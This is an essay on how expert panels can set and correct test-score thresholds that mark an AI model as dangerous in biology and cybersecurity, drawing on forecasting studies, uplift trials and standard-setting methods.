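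The organisers split the experts into two groups, separating colleagues from the same organisation, and gave both groups the same material. One group reasoned that many criminals have little technical skill, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. The other group reasoned that real attacks are messy, that success on isolated puzzles means little, and that few people know how to use a model well. The final estimates for a model that could solve a 42-minute task ranged from 35 to 45% in the first group and 27 to 28% in the second.

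If a company had defined a dangerous model as one that raises the criminals' chance to 40%, the first group would have considered this model roughly borderline. The second group estimated only 30% even for a model that could solve a task three times as long. The two groups would have pictured quite different borderline models before reading any test questions, and all their item probabilities would have differed as a result.

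The workshop was a pilot with few experts, who had about 15 minutes for each task. Some misunderstood the question, and others weren't sure whether the imagined model could solve the task every time or only once. Clearer instructions might have brought the groups closer, but they wouldn't settle the main disagreement, which was about how much puzzle-solving reveals about real attacks. Murray and colleagues call the distance between test results and their real-world meaning the inference gap. They think that more puzzles of the same kind won't close it, but that measuring uplift directly would help.

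Errors in ranking questions by difficulty threaten the cut score less, because a judge who rates one question too hard and another too easy can still get the total right. But these errors don't cancel out on a test that lacks one kind of question. Judges who assume that questions hard for people are also hard for AI will underrate a model on those questions. A safety test made up mostly of specialist questions has few easy ones to offset this, so the judges' errors would lower the cut score.

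### How far a linking error moves the cut score

Suppose a panel estimates that a borderline dangerous model has probabilities of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 of answering five questions correctly. The cut score is the average, 50%. The table shows what the probabilities should be if a truly borderline model is 1 log-odds unit better or worse than the panel imagined.

| Question | Panel's estimate | Model is better by 1 | Model is worse by 1 |
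|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| E | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Cut score | 50% | 72% | 28% |

If the borderline model is better than the panel thought, the right cut score is about 72%. Evaluators who use 50% will flag every model that scores between 50 and 72%, although none of them is dangerous. If the borderline model is worse than the panel thought, the right cut score is about 28%, and evaluators will clear dangerous models that score between 28 and 50%.

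Past forecasts suggest that an error of 1 in log-odds is plausible. The median forecast for Cybench at the end of 2025 missed by about that much, and the 2021 forecast for MATH missed by nearly 2. Those misses include errors about timing, so they don't show how large a panel's errors would be.

An error of 1 in the cut score equals about 14 months of AI progress, at the pace the leading score on the virology test rose between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3. If the cut score is that much too low, developers will start restricting their models more than a year too early, and if it is that much too high, they will release dangerous models for more than a year before any model reaches it.

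Most people would consider a missed warning worse than a false alarm, just as they would consider it worse to license an unqualified pilot than to reject a qualified one. But false alarms also do harm. Zieky and Perie point out that if one of the two errors did no harm, nobody would need a cut score. If false alarms were harmless, developers could treat every model as dangerous. In practice, doing so would withhold help from legitimate scientists, and people who have seen several false alarms may ignore a real one.

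### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Judges' errors on individual questions mostly cancel out in the total if the errors are independent. If each item probability on a 50-question test is off by about 0.2 in a random direction, the total will typically be off by 0.2 × √50, or about 1.4 questions, which moves the cut score by about 3 percentage points. Averaging the totals of ten judges reduces this error to less than 1 point if the judges' errors are also independent of one another.

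An error of 0.2 in the same direction on every question moves the cut score by 20 percentage points, however many questions there are. Real errors fall somewhere between this case and fully independent errors. The table gives the typical shift when each item probability is off by about 0.2 and the errors are partly correlated across questions.

| Correlation between errors | 50 questions | 200 questions |
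|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 0.1 | 6.9 points | 6.5 points |
| 0.25 | 10.3 points | 10.1 points |
| 1 (identical) | 20 points | 20 points |

Even a correlation of 0.1 more than doubles the error on a 50-question test, and making the test four times as long then hardly reduces that error.

The assumed error of 0.2 per question is slightly pessimistic. The eight clinical teachers studied by Tavakol and colleagues were off by 0.14 per question on average on one of the two exams. But that figure leaves out errors in the predicted total score, which are more dangerous. The researchers compared each teacher's ratings with the success rates of a student who would earn exactly the total that the teacher had predicted, so a teacher who predicted the wrong total could still do well on this measure.

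Random errors can also bias the cut score upward when the questions are very hard. Suppose the borderline model has a 0.05 chance of answering each question correctly, and judges are as likely to be 0.2 too high as 0.2 too low. Estimates can't be negative, so half will be 0.25 and half will be 0. The average is 0.125, which makes the cut score 12.5% instead of 5%. This could easily happen to a panel that rates questions chosen because models fail them.

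Studies of ordinary exams suggest that judges on the same panel share errors. Novaković (2008), in *The influence of performance data on awarders' estimates in Angoff awarding meetings*, followed seven judges who set pass marks for two short tests for fitness instructors. On the first test, the judges recommended 77% both before and after a discussion without data on students' results, but borderline students averaged 66%. On the second test, after seeing how students in general had done on each question, they recommended 69%, and borderline students averaged 63%. On average, the judges all expected too much of the borderline students.

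Agreement within a panel is weak evidence that the panel is right. In Murray and colleagues' workshop, discussion narrowed the first group's estimates for the 42-minute task from 35–55% to 35–45%, and the second group's range from about 5 points to 1. But the gap between the groups' averages fell only from about 16 points to 14. An organiser who had run only the second group would have seen near-perfect agreement and no sign that another group would disagree.

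This is also a known problem on professional panels. *An Examination of the Replicability of Angoff Standard Setting Results* (Clauser, Margolis and Clauser, 2014) covers six exercises in which three separate panels each set a standard. In four of the six, differences between panels accounted for much of the total error. The paper concludes that the spread within a single panel should be treated as the minimum variation to expect if the exercise were repeated.

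Adding judges reduces only the errors that they don't share. *Insights into the Angoff method*, a simulation study, finds that about 15 judges are enough for a test of 80 or more questions. It also recommends mixing levels of expertise unless there is clear evidence that the experts are no stricter than the other judges. Even three panels could share an error if all their members come from the same profession and have the same mistaken idea of what AI can do.

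### The virology milestone as an informal cut score

In one case, experts tied a test score to a level of danger, as a cut score does. The median expert in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* thought the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold, to 1.5%, if AI matched a top team on SecureBio's virology test. OpenAI's o3 did so years earlier than most of the experts expected.

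This case is useful because it avoids most of the other errors. The score comes from virologists who took the test, so nobody had to estimate item probabilities, and the experts' mistake about the date doesn't affect where the threshold should be. Only the link between the score and the danger still needs to be checked.

In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues gave some beginners AI models, including o3, and this group was no more likely to complete the core laboratory tasks than the group that had only the internet. If reaching the team's score makes a model dangerous because the model lets beginners do what virologists can do, o3 should have helped these beginners a great deal. The trial is a partial check, but it suggests that the team's score is too low a threshold for danger.

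The trial was small and could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate, but a fivefold increase in risk would probably require much more than a doubling. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues put the risk at only 1.3% even if half of the AI group succeeded in a repeat of the trial. On this scale, a score that raises the risk to 1.5% would have to mean that more than half of beginners succeed with AI. The trial was large enough to rule out such a high success rate for people like its participants, since Hong and colleagues' estimate for a typical task has an upper limit of 2.6 times the success rate without AI.

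The choice of participants is a more serious objection, because 84% of them scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience. AI may help trained biologists more, and the survey asked about epidemics caused by anyone, including trained people and people who cause one by accident. Even if the score greatly overstates how much AI helps a beginner, it could be a reasonable warning about how much AI helps someone with a biology degree. The trial can't settle whether it is, because so few of its participants had much biology experience.

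AI Frontiers argues for taking the score seriously because of how many people AI could help, regardless of how much it helps each one. Only a few hundred people have trained in top virology programmes, and none has wanted to start a pandemic. If AI gives the same skills to hundreds of millions of people, some of them will have worse intentions. This assumes that people gain an expert's skills by getting expert answers from a model, but the trial found little sign of that. The argument would still have some force if AI slightly raised the success rate of a very large number of people.

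The virology test also measures a different skill, troubleshooting, while participants in the trial had to do the work from the beginning. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, a task for which step-by-step instructions are useful. In that task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. AI helped least with assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Someone whose experiment is already under way might benefit more from o3's troubleshooting than these participants did. But participants could retry each task as often as they liked and failed a lot, so they had many chances to use it too. Still, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

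Newer models are much stronger, so we shouldn't assume from the trial that today's models are harmless. But the trial still counts against the threshold, because o3 reached it. If o3 was harmless and a later model with a much higher score is dangerous, the right threshold lies somewhere between the two scores, and the experts set it too low.

The experts may not have meant that a model like o3 would itself be dangerous, since some of the increase in risk may have come from stronger models they expected to follow. The risk also depends on more than skill. When Parry and colleagues' forecasters learned the trial's result, they lowered their estimates of what beginners could achieve in the laboratory much more than their estimates of the chance of an epidemic. The threshold was probably too low as a prediction of what o3 would do for beginners, but nobody can yet say whether it was too low for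 trained people.

### Will a panel set the cut too low or too high?

Judges' item probabilities may be too low for two reasons. If judges underestimate how well a model of given ability does on written questions, their probabilities will be too low. If they also overestimate how much a given level of knowledge helps people do harm, they will picture too weak a model, which lowers the probabilities further. The two errors add up in log-odds, so two modest errors of 0.5 would lower a correct cut score of 72% to about 50%. The virology milestone fits this account, at least for beginners.

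Other mistakes would make the cut too high. Novaković's judges overrated borderline students, and a panel might overrate a borderline dangerous model if the word "dangerous" makes its members think of something impressive. Judges may also define danger by reference to human experts and then overrate the experts. Specialists averaged 22% on the virology test, so a panel that defined a dangerous model as one with a virologist's knowledge, and guessed that virologists would score 60%, would clear a model that scored twice as high as real virologists. Judges who assume that today's models must be safe, or who rate very hard questions, would also tend to set the cut too high.

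It's also possible that the record doesn't show the direction at all. No published study seems to have compared a panel's item probabilities for a level of danger with the results of a model that later proved to be at that level. Nearly all the forecasts in the record were about real models and dates, and the few that linked a score to danger came from a handful of studies. Zieky and Perie go further and say that no true cut scores exist for judges to find, only the combined opinions of the people involved. That seems right for a school exam, where educators decide what "proficient" means, but it is less convincing for a dangerous model. Once a policy specifies how much harm, by whom and how likely, whether a model meets the description is a matter of fact, even if it is very hard to determine.

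The likely direction of a panel's error depends on how it defines danger and who its members are, so the record doesn't justify adding a fixed correction to every panel's numbers. If biologists who rarely use AI define danger as substantial help to beginners, their cut score will probably be too low. If a panel defines danger as expert-level knowledge and hasn't seen how real experts do on the test, its cut score will probably be too high. In either case, an error of 1 in log-odds would not be surprising, so the correct value for an unchecked cut score of 50% could be anywhere from about 28 to 72%.

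### Thresholds that may already have been crossed

Timing errors need not affect where a panel puts the cut score, but they affect how soon a cut score seems necessary. The Forecasting Research Institute tested teams of virologists only after its survey, and by then a model had matched the best teams. Going by the experts' forecasts, nobody would have had a reason to check for about five years.

Something similar may have happened in cybersecurity. Murray and colleagues' experts thought that a model able to solve the hardest Cybench tasks would raise the criminals' chance of success from 25% to between 40% and 65%. When they met, the best models could reliably solve only tasks that took the fastest human teams up to about half an hour. By the end of 2025, the highest score on Cybench was 82%, or about 33 of the 40 tasks. That score doesn't measure how reliably the model could solve each task,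 but within about a year AI had come close to the level that the experts associated with serious help for criminals.

A panel can use the trend to estimate how long it has before a model reaches the cut score. If the best published model scores 30% and the cut score is 50%, the gap is 0.85 in log-odds, which AI would close in about a year if it improved as fast as it did on the virology test. The panel may have less time than that, because some laboratory may already have a stronger model. A panel that needs six months to recruit judges, hold meetings and publish a cut score could use up most of the time available.

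The simplest precaution is to run the strongest available models on the test before announcing the cut score. If one of them already scores above it, either the model is dangerous or the cut score is wrong, and the organisers need to find out which. A trial that finds little uplift would be a good reason to raise the cut score, but the organisers may be tempted to raise it merely because many people already use the model and it seems harmless.

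## How to collect and correct a panel's item probabilities

Nobody can check a panel's item probabilities for a borderline dangerous model, but the organisers can check how well the same judges predict real models and use the results to correct the panel's numbers. The procedure below does this in eight steps. A few groups have tried parts of it, but none seems to have published an exercise that includes all eight.

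### The closest published exercise

After their pilot workshop on Cybench, the same researchers ran a longer study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. For one of them, ransomware against a small or medium-sized company, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change each part of the attack. They estimated both probabilities, such as the chance of getting into the network, and quantities, such as the number of attackers. As in the pilot, the experts imagined five levels of AI, each defined by the hardest task the model could solve. They then discussed their answers in an online meeting led by superforecasters and gave a second set of estimates.

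The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't go above 1. The correlation between the width of an expert's stated range and her distance from the group's average was only 0.38 on average, and 0.08 for one expert. It should have been higher if the experts knew when they disagreed with their peers, because an expert who knows this should usually give a wider range. An organiser therefore can't rely on the width of an expert's range to show when she is likely to be wrong.

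The models for the other attacks used estimates from a language model playing the part of experts. In these models, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine cases. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and there are no real outcomes to score them against.

These experts estimated a level of danger from a test result, whereas an Angoff panel starts with a level of danger and estimates the test result. Organisers could check one kind of estimate against the other. If one panel sets the cut score at 60%, a separate panel could estimate how much a model that scores 60% would help an attacker. If the second panel answers "hardly at all", one of the two panels is wrong.

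### Step 1: Describe the model by what it lets people do

A description of what people could do with the model avoids two problems with a comparison such as "slightly better than GPT-6 Astra". The comparison relies on Astra being harmless, and any mistake the judges make about Astra carries over to their view of the new model. The description also stays the same when newer models come out, though a comparison is the easiest for judges to picture.

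*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* recommends choosing a threshold that an expert can recognise and explaining why a model at that level makes the harm more likely. One example is a model that can write malicious code and move through a network with a high chance of escaping standard security software. Evaluators can test this against particular products. In biology, the threshold could be a trial result. For example, a borderline dangerous model might be one that raises beginners' success rate on Active Site's core laboratory tasks from 5% to 25%, a result that Parry and colleagues' forecasters linked to a 0.7% annual risk of a large epidemic. That estimate is rough, but it lets policymakers argue about how much risk to accept while the panel works on what a model would need to know.

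The description needs more detail than organisers tend to expect. In Murray and colleagues' pilot workshop, the experts asked how well defended the target was, how good the criminals were at using AI, and how long they had. The description should also specify how many attempts and which tools the model gets on the test.

The panel may need more than one description. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, a blog post by the AI security testing company Irregular, points out that several combinations of abilities can make the same attack possible, and that a model is dangerous if it has any one of them. For example, a model could help an attacker by planning well even if it troubleshoots badly, or the reverse. A single total score would not distinguish between these cases, so the panel could set a cut score for each part of the test and treat a model as dangerous if it meets the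 requirements for either kind of help.

Judges also need to know what such a model could and couldn't do. For this, school examiners use a written summary of what students at each level can do. Zieky and Perie note that the people who write the summary need not be the ones who later judge the questions.

### Step 2: Choose the judges

For judging individual test takers, Zieky and Perie want judges who know both what the test takers can do and what level is good enough. If no one knows both, they suggest choosing people who know one and telling them the other. A virologist may know what a person needs to learn to do harm, but may never have used an AI model. Someone who tests AI models for a living is likely to know the models but not the virology. A superforecaster may know neither, but is used to stating probabilities and revising them.

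The record doesn't show whether subject specialists, AI evaluators or superforecasters would judge items best. Domain experts forecast AI benchmarks more accurately than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were more accurate on the Active Site trial, and both groups' forecasts for the virology test were years too late. None of those comparisons involved single items. The safest plan is probably to have subject specialists write the description in step 1, put all three groups on the panel, and use the calibration items to see who judges well.

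Organisers will have to invite many more people than the usual 10 to 15 judges they need. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts for their nine-person study. For the pilot they invited 20, and only seven answered every question. Each expert in the larger study had to give 50 estimates per round, with ranges and reasons, and the researchers say that such a process takes weeks or months. Judges can give item probabilities faster because each is a single number, but a test of 100 questions with 100 calibration items still requires 200 judgements from each judge before any discussion.

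Fourteen judges can work as two separate panels of seven, which costs little more than a single panel of fourteen and shows whether a different group would have set a different cut score.

### Step 3: Have the judges predict calibration items first

A calibration item is a question whose result the organisers know and the judges don't. The organisers run an existing model on a set of these questions, preferably many times each. The judges must estimate the model's chance of answering each one correctly before they see any results, because afterwards nobody can measure how far off their estimates would have been.

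The calibration items should resemble the real test as closely as possible. If the test consists of long troubleshooting questions and the calibration items are short factual ones, the panel's measured error may reflect the wrong skill. The simplest way to get a good match is to write one large set of questions and choose the calibration items from it at random. The organisers should also check the answer key carefully.

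The order of the questions also matters. Participants in the pilot workshop saw the tasks from easiest to hardest, and some felt pushed to raise their estimate each time. Showing the tasks in random order avoids this.

Organisers must also decide whether judges see the correct answers. According to Zieky and Perie, seeing the answer may make a question look easier than it is, which raises the cut score. But judges who don't see it may feel that the organisers are testing them, and will work more slowly. They propose that judges take the test first and receive the answers afterwards. If several specialists then reject the official answer to the same question, the question may be faulty.

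Calibration items also help organisers spot judges who have misunderstood the task. In Murray and colleagues' larger study, one of the nine experts gave an estimate that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, and another gave the same number for all five levels of AI. Nobody could be certain that either expert was wrong. With calibration items, an organiser can see when a judge's estimates are unrelated to the results and talk to her before the real judging starts.

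### Step 4: Show results from existing models, then ask again

Zieky and Perie describe a common practice in which judges estimate without data, see and discuss how real test takers did, and then estimate again. For an AI panel, the data would be the share of attempts on which several existing models answered each question correctly.

This information is valuable because one model's results are often the best guide to another's, but judges may anchor on it and add nothing. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for AI forecasters, provides some evidence about both effects. Half of its questions come from prediction markets, and most entrants see the market's price before they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark, uses an index on which a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50. The benchmark's own baseline models scored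 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but they would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price. Seeing the price helped them, and adjusting it made their forecasts worse. The superforecasters, who also saw the price, scored about 75.6, so skilled forecasters can improve on the price.

A panel can run the same comparison on its calibration items, with a baseline that predicts the new model will do as well on each question as the existing models did. If the judges can't beat that baseline, their adjustments are probably adding noise.

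Feedback also complicates the later correction. Once judges have seen how badly they underestimated a model, they will change their estimates, so the error that the organisers measured in the first round no longer describes the second. The organisers should therefore hold back half of the calibration items, ask about them after the feedback, and use only the errors on those items to correct second-round estimates. If they used the first-round errors, they might correct the same mistake twice.

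Discussion helps most when someone has misread the question. In the pilot, the baseline chance of success was 25%, and one expert estimated 75% with help from a model that could solve only the easiest task. After the discussion, the expert lowered the estimate to 30%. Zieky and Perie suggest displaying everyone's numbers and moving on if they are within about 10 points of each other. Otherwise, they suggest asking one of the judges with the highest numbers and one with the lowest to explain their reasoning. The judges don't have to agree. The pilot used a similar method, in which experts talk to clear up ambiguity and share evidence, and the organisers then combine their differing estimates mathematically.

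When forecasters agree after feedback, it is hard to tell whether they learned the same thing from the evidence or copied each other. Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave much closer estimates of the risk of an epidemic after they saw both the results of the laboratory trial and one another's answers.

Examiners often tell judges how many students would pass under the tentative cut score. Organisers of an AI panel should withhold the equivalent data, because panellists who learned which popular models were already above the cut would be tempted to raise it.

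### Step 5: Combine the answers

The median is the usual way to combine forecasts, and it limits the effect of a judge who has misread the question. But it can give odd totals when the organisers add up many estimates. In this example, three judges rate two questions.

| | Question A | Question B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Judge 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Judge 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
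| Median | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Taking the median for each question and adding the results gives a cut score of 0.4 out of 2. Adding up each judge's estimates first and then taking the median gives 1.0. The mean gives 0.8 either way. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest, is a sensible compromise for item probabilities. The organisers should choose a method before they see the answers.

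The alternative is to give better judges more weight. The best-known method is Roger Cooke's classical model. Experts first answer calibration questions about quantities. For each quantity, they give a low, a middle and a high figure, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Each expert then gets a calibration score, which is the probability that an expert whose ranges were honest and accurate would do at least this badly by luck, and an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but anyone whose calibration score is below a minimum gets no weight. For example, an expert who answers 20 calibration questions should find about one true value above her high figures. If she finds eight, her weight will be practically zero, however narrow her ranges are.

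Item probabilities don't come with ranges, so a panel would have to adapt the method. The organisers could group the calibration items into batches of ten and ask for a low, middle and high guess of how many items in each batch the model will answer correctly. The most weight would then go to judges who predict totals well, the skill that matters most for a cut score.

Weighting judges by accuracy takes a lot of data. If two judges' Brier penalties typically differ by 0.2 on a single question, the difference between their averages over 30 questions has a standard error of about 0.04. *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a gap of only 0.02 between superforecasters and the best AI model in October 2025. A panel would need about 400 calibration items to detect a gap that small reliably. With 50 or 100, it makes more sense to exclude judges who clearly can't do the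 task and weight the rest equally, as Murray and colleagues did with all nine of their experts.

### Step 6: Fit a correction

The organisers now have the panel's combined estimate for each calibration item and the model's actual results. They can look for a formula that turns the first into the best prediction of the second. A standard one is a straight line in log-odds:

corrected log-odds = *a* + *b* × judged log-odds

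Statisticians call this Platt scaling. The organisers find *a* and *b* with logistic regression, which picks the values that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable. People who build AI forecasters also use Platt scaling. For example, the system in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* averages several runs in log-odds and then applies a version of it.

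Suppose that the fit gives *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.7.

| Judged probability | Judged log-odds | Times 0.7 | Plus 0.8 | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −2.94 | −2.06 | −1.26 | 0.22 |
| 0.30 | −0.85 | −0.59 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| 0.97 | 3.48 | 2.43 | 3.23 | 0.96 |

The 0.8 means that the judges underrated the model, which succeeded 69% of the time when they said 50%. The 0.7 means that their estimates were too spread out, so the formula pulls them together. A *b* above 1 would push them apart, which suits judges whose estimates bunch towards the middle. With these numbers, the formula raises every estimate below about 0.94 and slightly lowers those above it. For a five-question test with judged probabilities of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the cut score rises from 50% to 68%.

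The formula corrects the average and spread of the probabilities, but not how they rank the questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that the Brier score splits into calibration and a part related to ranking. A correction like this improves only calibration.

The formula also has practical weaknesses. A judged probability of 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, so the organisers need to limit estimates to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99. On multiple-choice questions, the formula can produce a probability below the chance of guessing correctly. A formula fitted to few items is also imprecise. If the model makes one attempt at each of 100 calibration items, the standard error of *a* is about 0.2, so the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.2, which would put the five-question cut score anywhere from 60 to 76%. With 30 items the standard error is about 0.4, and a correction of 0.8 might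 be mostly due to chance.

### When the correction doesn't carry over

The biggest weakness is that calibration items measure the judges' error about existing models. The correction is accurate for a borderline dangerous model only if the judges make the same error about it, and there are good reasons to think they might not.

The judges could have underrated the existing model for two reasons. They may have known how capable it was in general but underestimated how well a model like that answers questions of this kind. They would make the same mistake about a borderline dangerous model, so the correction would apply there too. Alternatively, they may have had an outdated idea of how good this particular model is. That error needn't affect their estimates for a hypothetical model defined by what it lets people do. If it doesn't, applying the correction would wrongly raise the cut score from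 50% to 68%, and evaluators would clear dangerous models that score between those figures.

The organisers can partly separate the two by giving the judges the same kind of description as in step 1, but of an existing, unnamed model, and asking for its item probabilities. The models in the Active Site trial are candidates because the trial measured what beginners could do with them. The description would be imprecise, since participants used several models at once and few finished. But the judges would have to infer how a model answers questions from what it lets people do, which ordinary calibration items don't require.

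Repeating the calibration on several models of different strengths also helps. If *a* is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for a weak, a medium and a strong model, it is reasonable to expect a similar value for a slightly stronger one. If *a* is 1.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the judges' error depends on the model, and the correction for a stronger one is a guess.

Where there is serious doubt, the organisers can apply part of the correction. Halfway between no correction and the full one (*a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.85), the five-question cut score is 59%. Publishing the uncorrected, half-corrected and fully corrected scores would show readers how much the result depends on an assumption that nobody can test yet.

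### Step 7: Report a range and choose a margin

A panel should report a range for the cut score as well as a single number. The range should account for differences between judges, differences between panels, imprecision in the correction, and uncertainty about whether the correction applies in the new setting. The last can't be calculated, so someone has to estimate it.

The margin then depends on which mistake does more harm. If clearing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as restricting a harmless one, evaluators should restrict any model with more than a one in ten chance of being dangerous, because the expected harms of the two mistakes are equal at that probability (9 × 0.1 = 1 × 0.9). This puts the cut score at the 10th percentile of the range. The table shows where the cut score should go for a best estimate of 68% if the uncertainty is bell-shaped in log-odds.

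| Harm of a missed danger compared with a false alarm | Standard deviation of 0.5 | Standard deviation of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 68% | 68% |
| 3 times | 61% | 52% |
| 9 times | 53% | 37% |
| 19 times | 49% | 29% |

If errors of 1 in log-odds are as common as they seem, the second column is closer to the truth. When a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, reducing the uncertainty from 1 to 0.5 raises the cut score by 16 points. This is a strong reason to spend money on calibration items, even for a company that mainly wants to avoid false alarms.

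AI developers often set their margins differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes buffers measured in months or in "effective compute" (roughly, computing power adjusted for better algorithms). Evaluators choose a pass condition meant to show that a model is still that far from the threshold. The buffer is needed because models improve between evaluations. It doesn't account for uncertainty about the cut score, so evaluators should add the two margins together. At the pace of progress on the virology test, six months corresponds to about 0.43 in log-odds, so a six-month buffer would lower a cut score of 37% to 28%.

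Models already in wide use may reach a cut score that low. One solution is to set two cut scores, so that the lower can trigger a modest response, such as a new uplift trial, and the higher can trigger restrictions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety evaluations, gives an invented example in which eight biosecurity experts agree, after three rounds, that scores of 45 to 65% are moderately concerning and may call for more monitoring, and that higher scores could call for stronger safeguards. The example includes the experts' backgrounds and the number of rounds, but a real panel should also publish its calibration results.

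### Step 8: Keep the forecasts, score them and repeat

Zieky and Perie advise organisers to document a panel thoroughly enough that someone could reconstruct and defend every part of it after the participants have forgotten the details. For an AI panel, the record should include each judge's estimates from every round, the reasons for them, and what the judge had seen at the time.

Whenever a strong new model comes out, the judges can predict its answers to a set of calibration items before the organisers run it on them. This takes perhaps an afternoon and shows whether the correction from the previous model would have worked on the new one. The organisers should write new items each time, since old ones may end up in a model's training data. The description from step 1 should stay the same unless policymakers decide to accept a different level of risk.

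The panel may eventually become less important. Zieky and Perie also describe the contrasting groups method, in which judges sort real test takers into qualified and unqualified and look for the score that best separates them. If researchers run uplift trials on enough models, they could sort the models by how much each one helped people and set the cut score from the results. For some years there would be only a handful of models to sort, and a trial takes months. But even two or three models with known uplift would give a panel real results to compare its estimates with.

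Irregular suggests a way to avoid item probabilities. Evaluators group tasks by difficulty, measure a model's success rate at each level, and define its capability as the difficulty at which success falls below a fixed rate, such as 10%. This gives a clear measure of what a model can do but doesn't show which level is dangerous, a question Irregular leaves for later work.

### AI forecasters as extra judges

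Specialists are expensive and slow, so one shortcut is to add AI judges. The strongest evidence for them is the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), which found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, did better than superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, but the difference could be due to chance.

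One of the institute's own caveats is that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation. A new round is planned for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they normally work in teams, which do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the point about teams seems fair. *Not So Fast* also objects that the institute hasn't dealt with models copying market prices. The forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen.

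By Dominus's count, 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the market price they had seen, and none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of entries tested. A safety panel has no market price for its questions, so the 51.5 that baseline models scored without prices might be more relevant. But those models lacked the search tools and other aids that the best entries use. ForecastBench also has questions based on data series, such as economic statistics, and 17 systems rank above superforecasters on these in early results. These questions seem closer to predicting a model's answer from other models' answers to the same question, so an AI judge with access to past results might do well.

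AI models did badly in a test closer to the subject of this kind of panel. Wu, Lu and colleagues asked six models about 4,760 scientific advances from 2024 to 2026 (*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, 2026). On yes/no questions about whether an advance would happen, no model was right more than 53% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. The models were much better at choosing which of four methods would work, and GPT-5.4 scored 79%. They also predicted that advances would come later than they did, by an average of 5 to 36 months depending on the model.

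These were general-purpose models, and the best of them is older than the strongest models of autumn 2026. Many of the questions described one very specific finding, and it is hard for anyone to predict whether a particular paper will appear by a particular date. The direction of the error still matters to a panel. Biologists and superforecasters also expected AI to match virologists later than it did, so an AI judge may share the bias of the people it is supposed to check, and its agreement with them may only reflect that bias.

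Murray and colleagues compared how AI and human judges link test results to danger. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower, and the overall increase in risk implied by its estimates was sometimes less than a tenth of the human figure. Claude occasionally rated a model that could solve a harder task as less helpful to attackers. The five simulated experts agreed with one another more than the real ones did, probably because they were all the same model, so a panel should count them as one judge.

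AI may be more useful as an assistant. In *AI-augmented predictions*, people helped by a language model instructed to forecast well were 41% more accurate than people given a weaker model that offered no forecasting advice. Even an assistant designed to give noisy advice improved accuracy by 29%. Both figures exclude one question with extreme results, and the researchers caution that the pattern may not be robust. They found no consistent sign that the assistant made people's forecasts more alike, which would be the main worry if a whole panel used the same one.

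An AI judge can rate thousands of calibration items in a day, so the organisers can measure its errors precisely and tell within a week whether it deserves any weight. They should test it on the same items as the human judges, publish its estimates separately from the panel's, and fit a separate correction, because language models tend to overrate their own chances, at least on programming tasks, while people have mostly underrated them. The human judges should give their answers before seeing the AI's, which they would probably anchor on.
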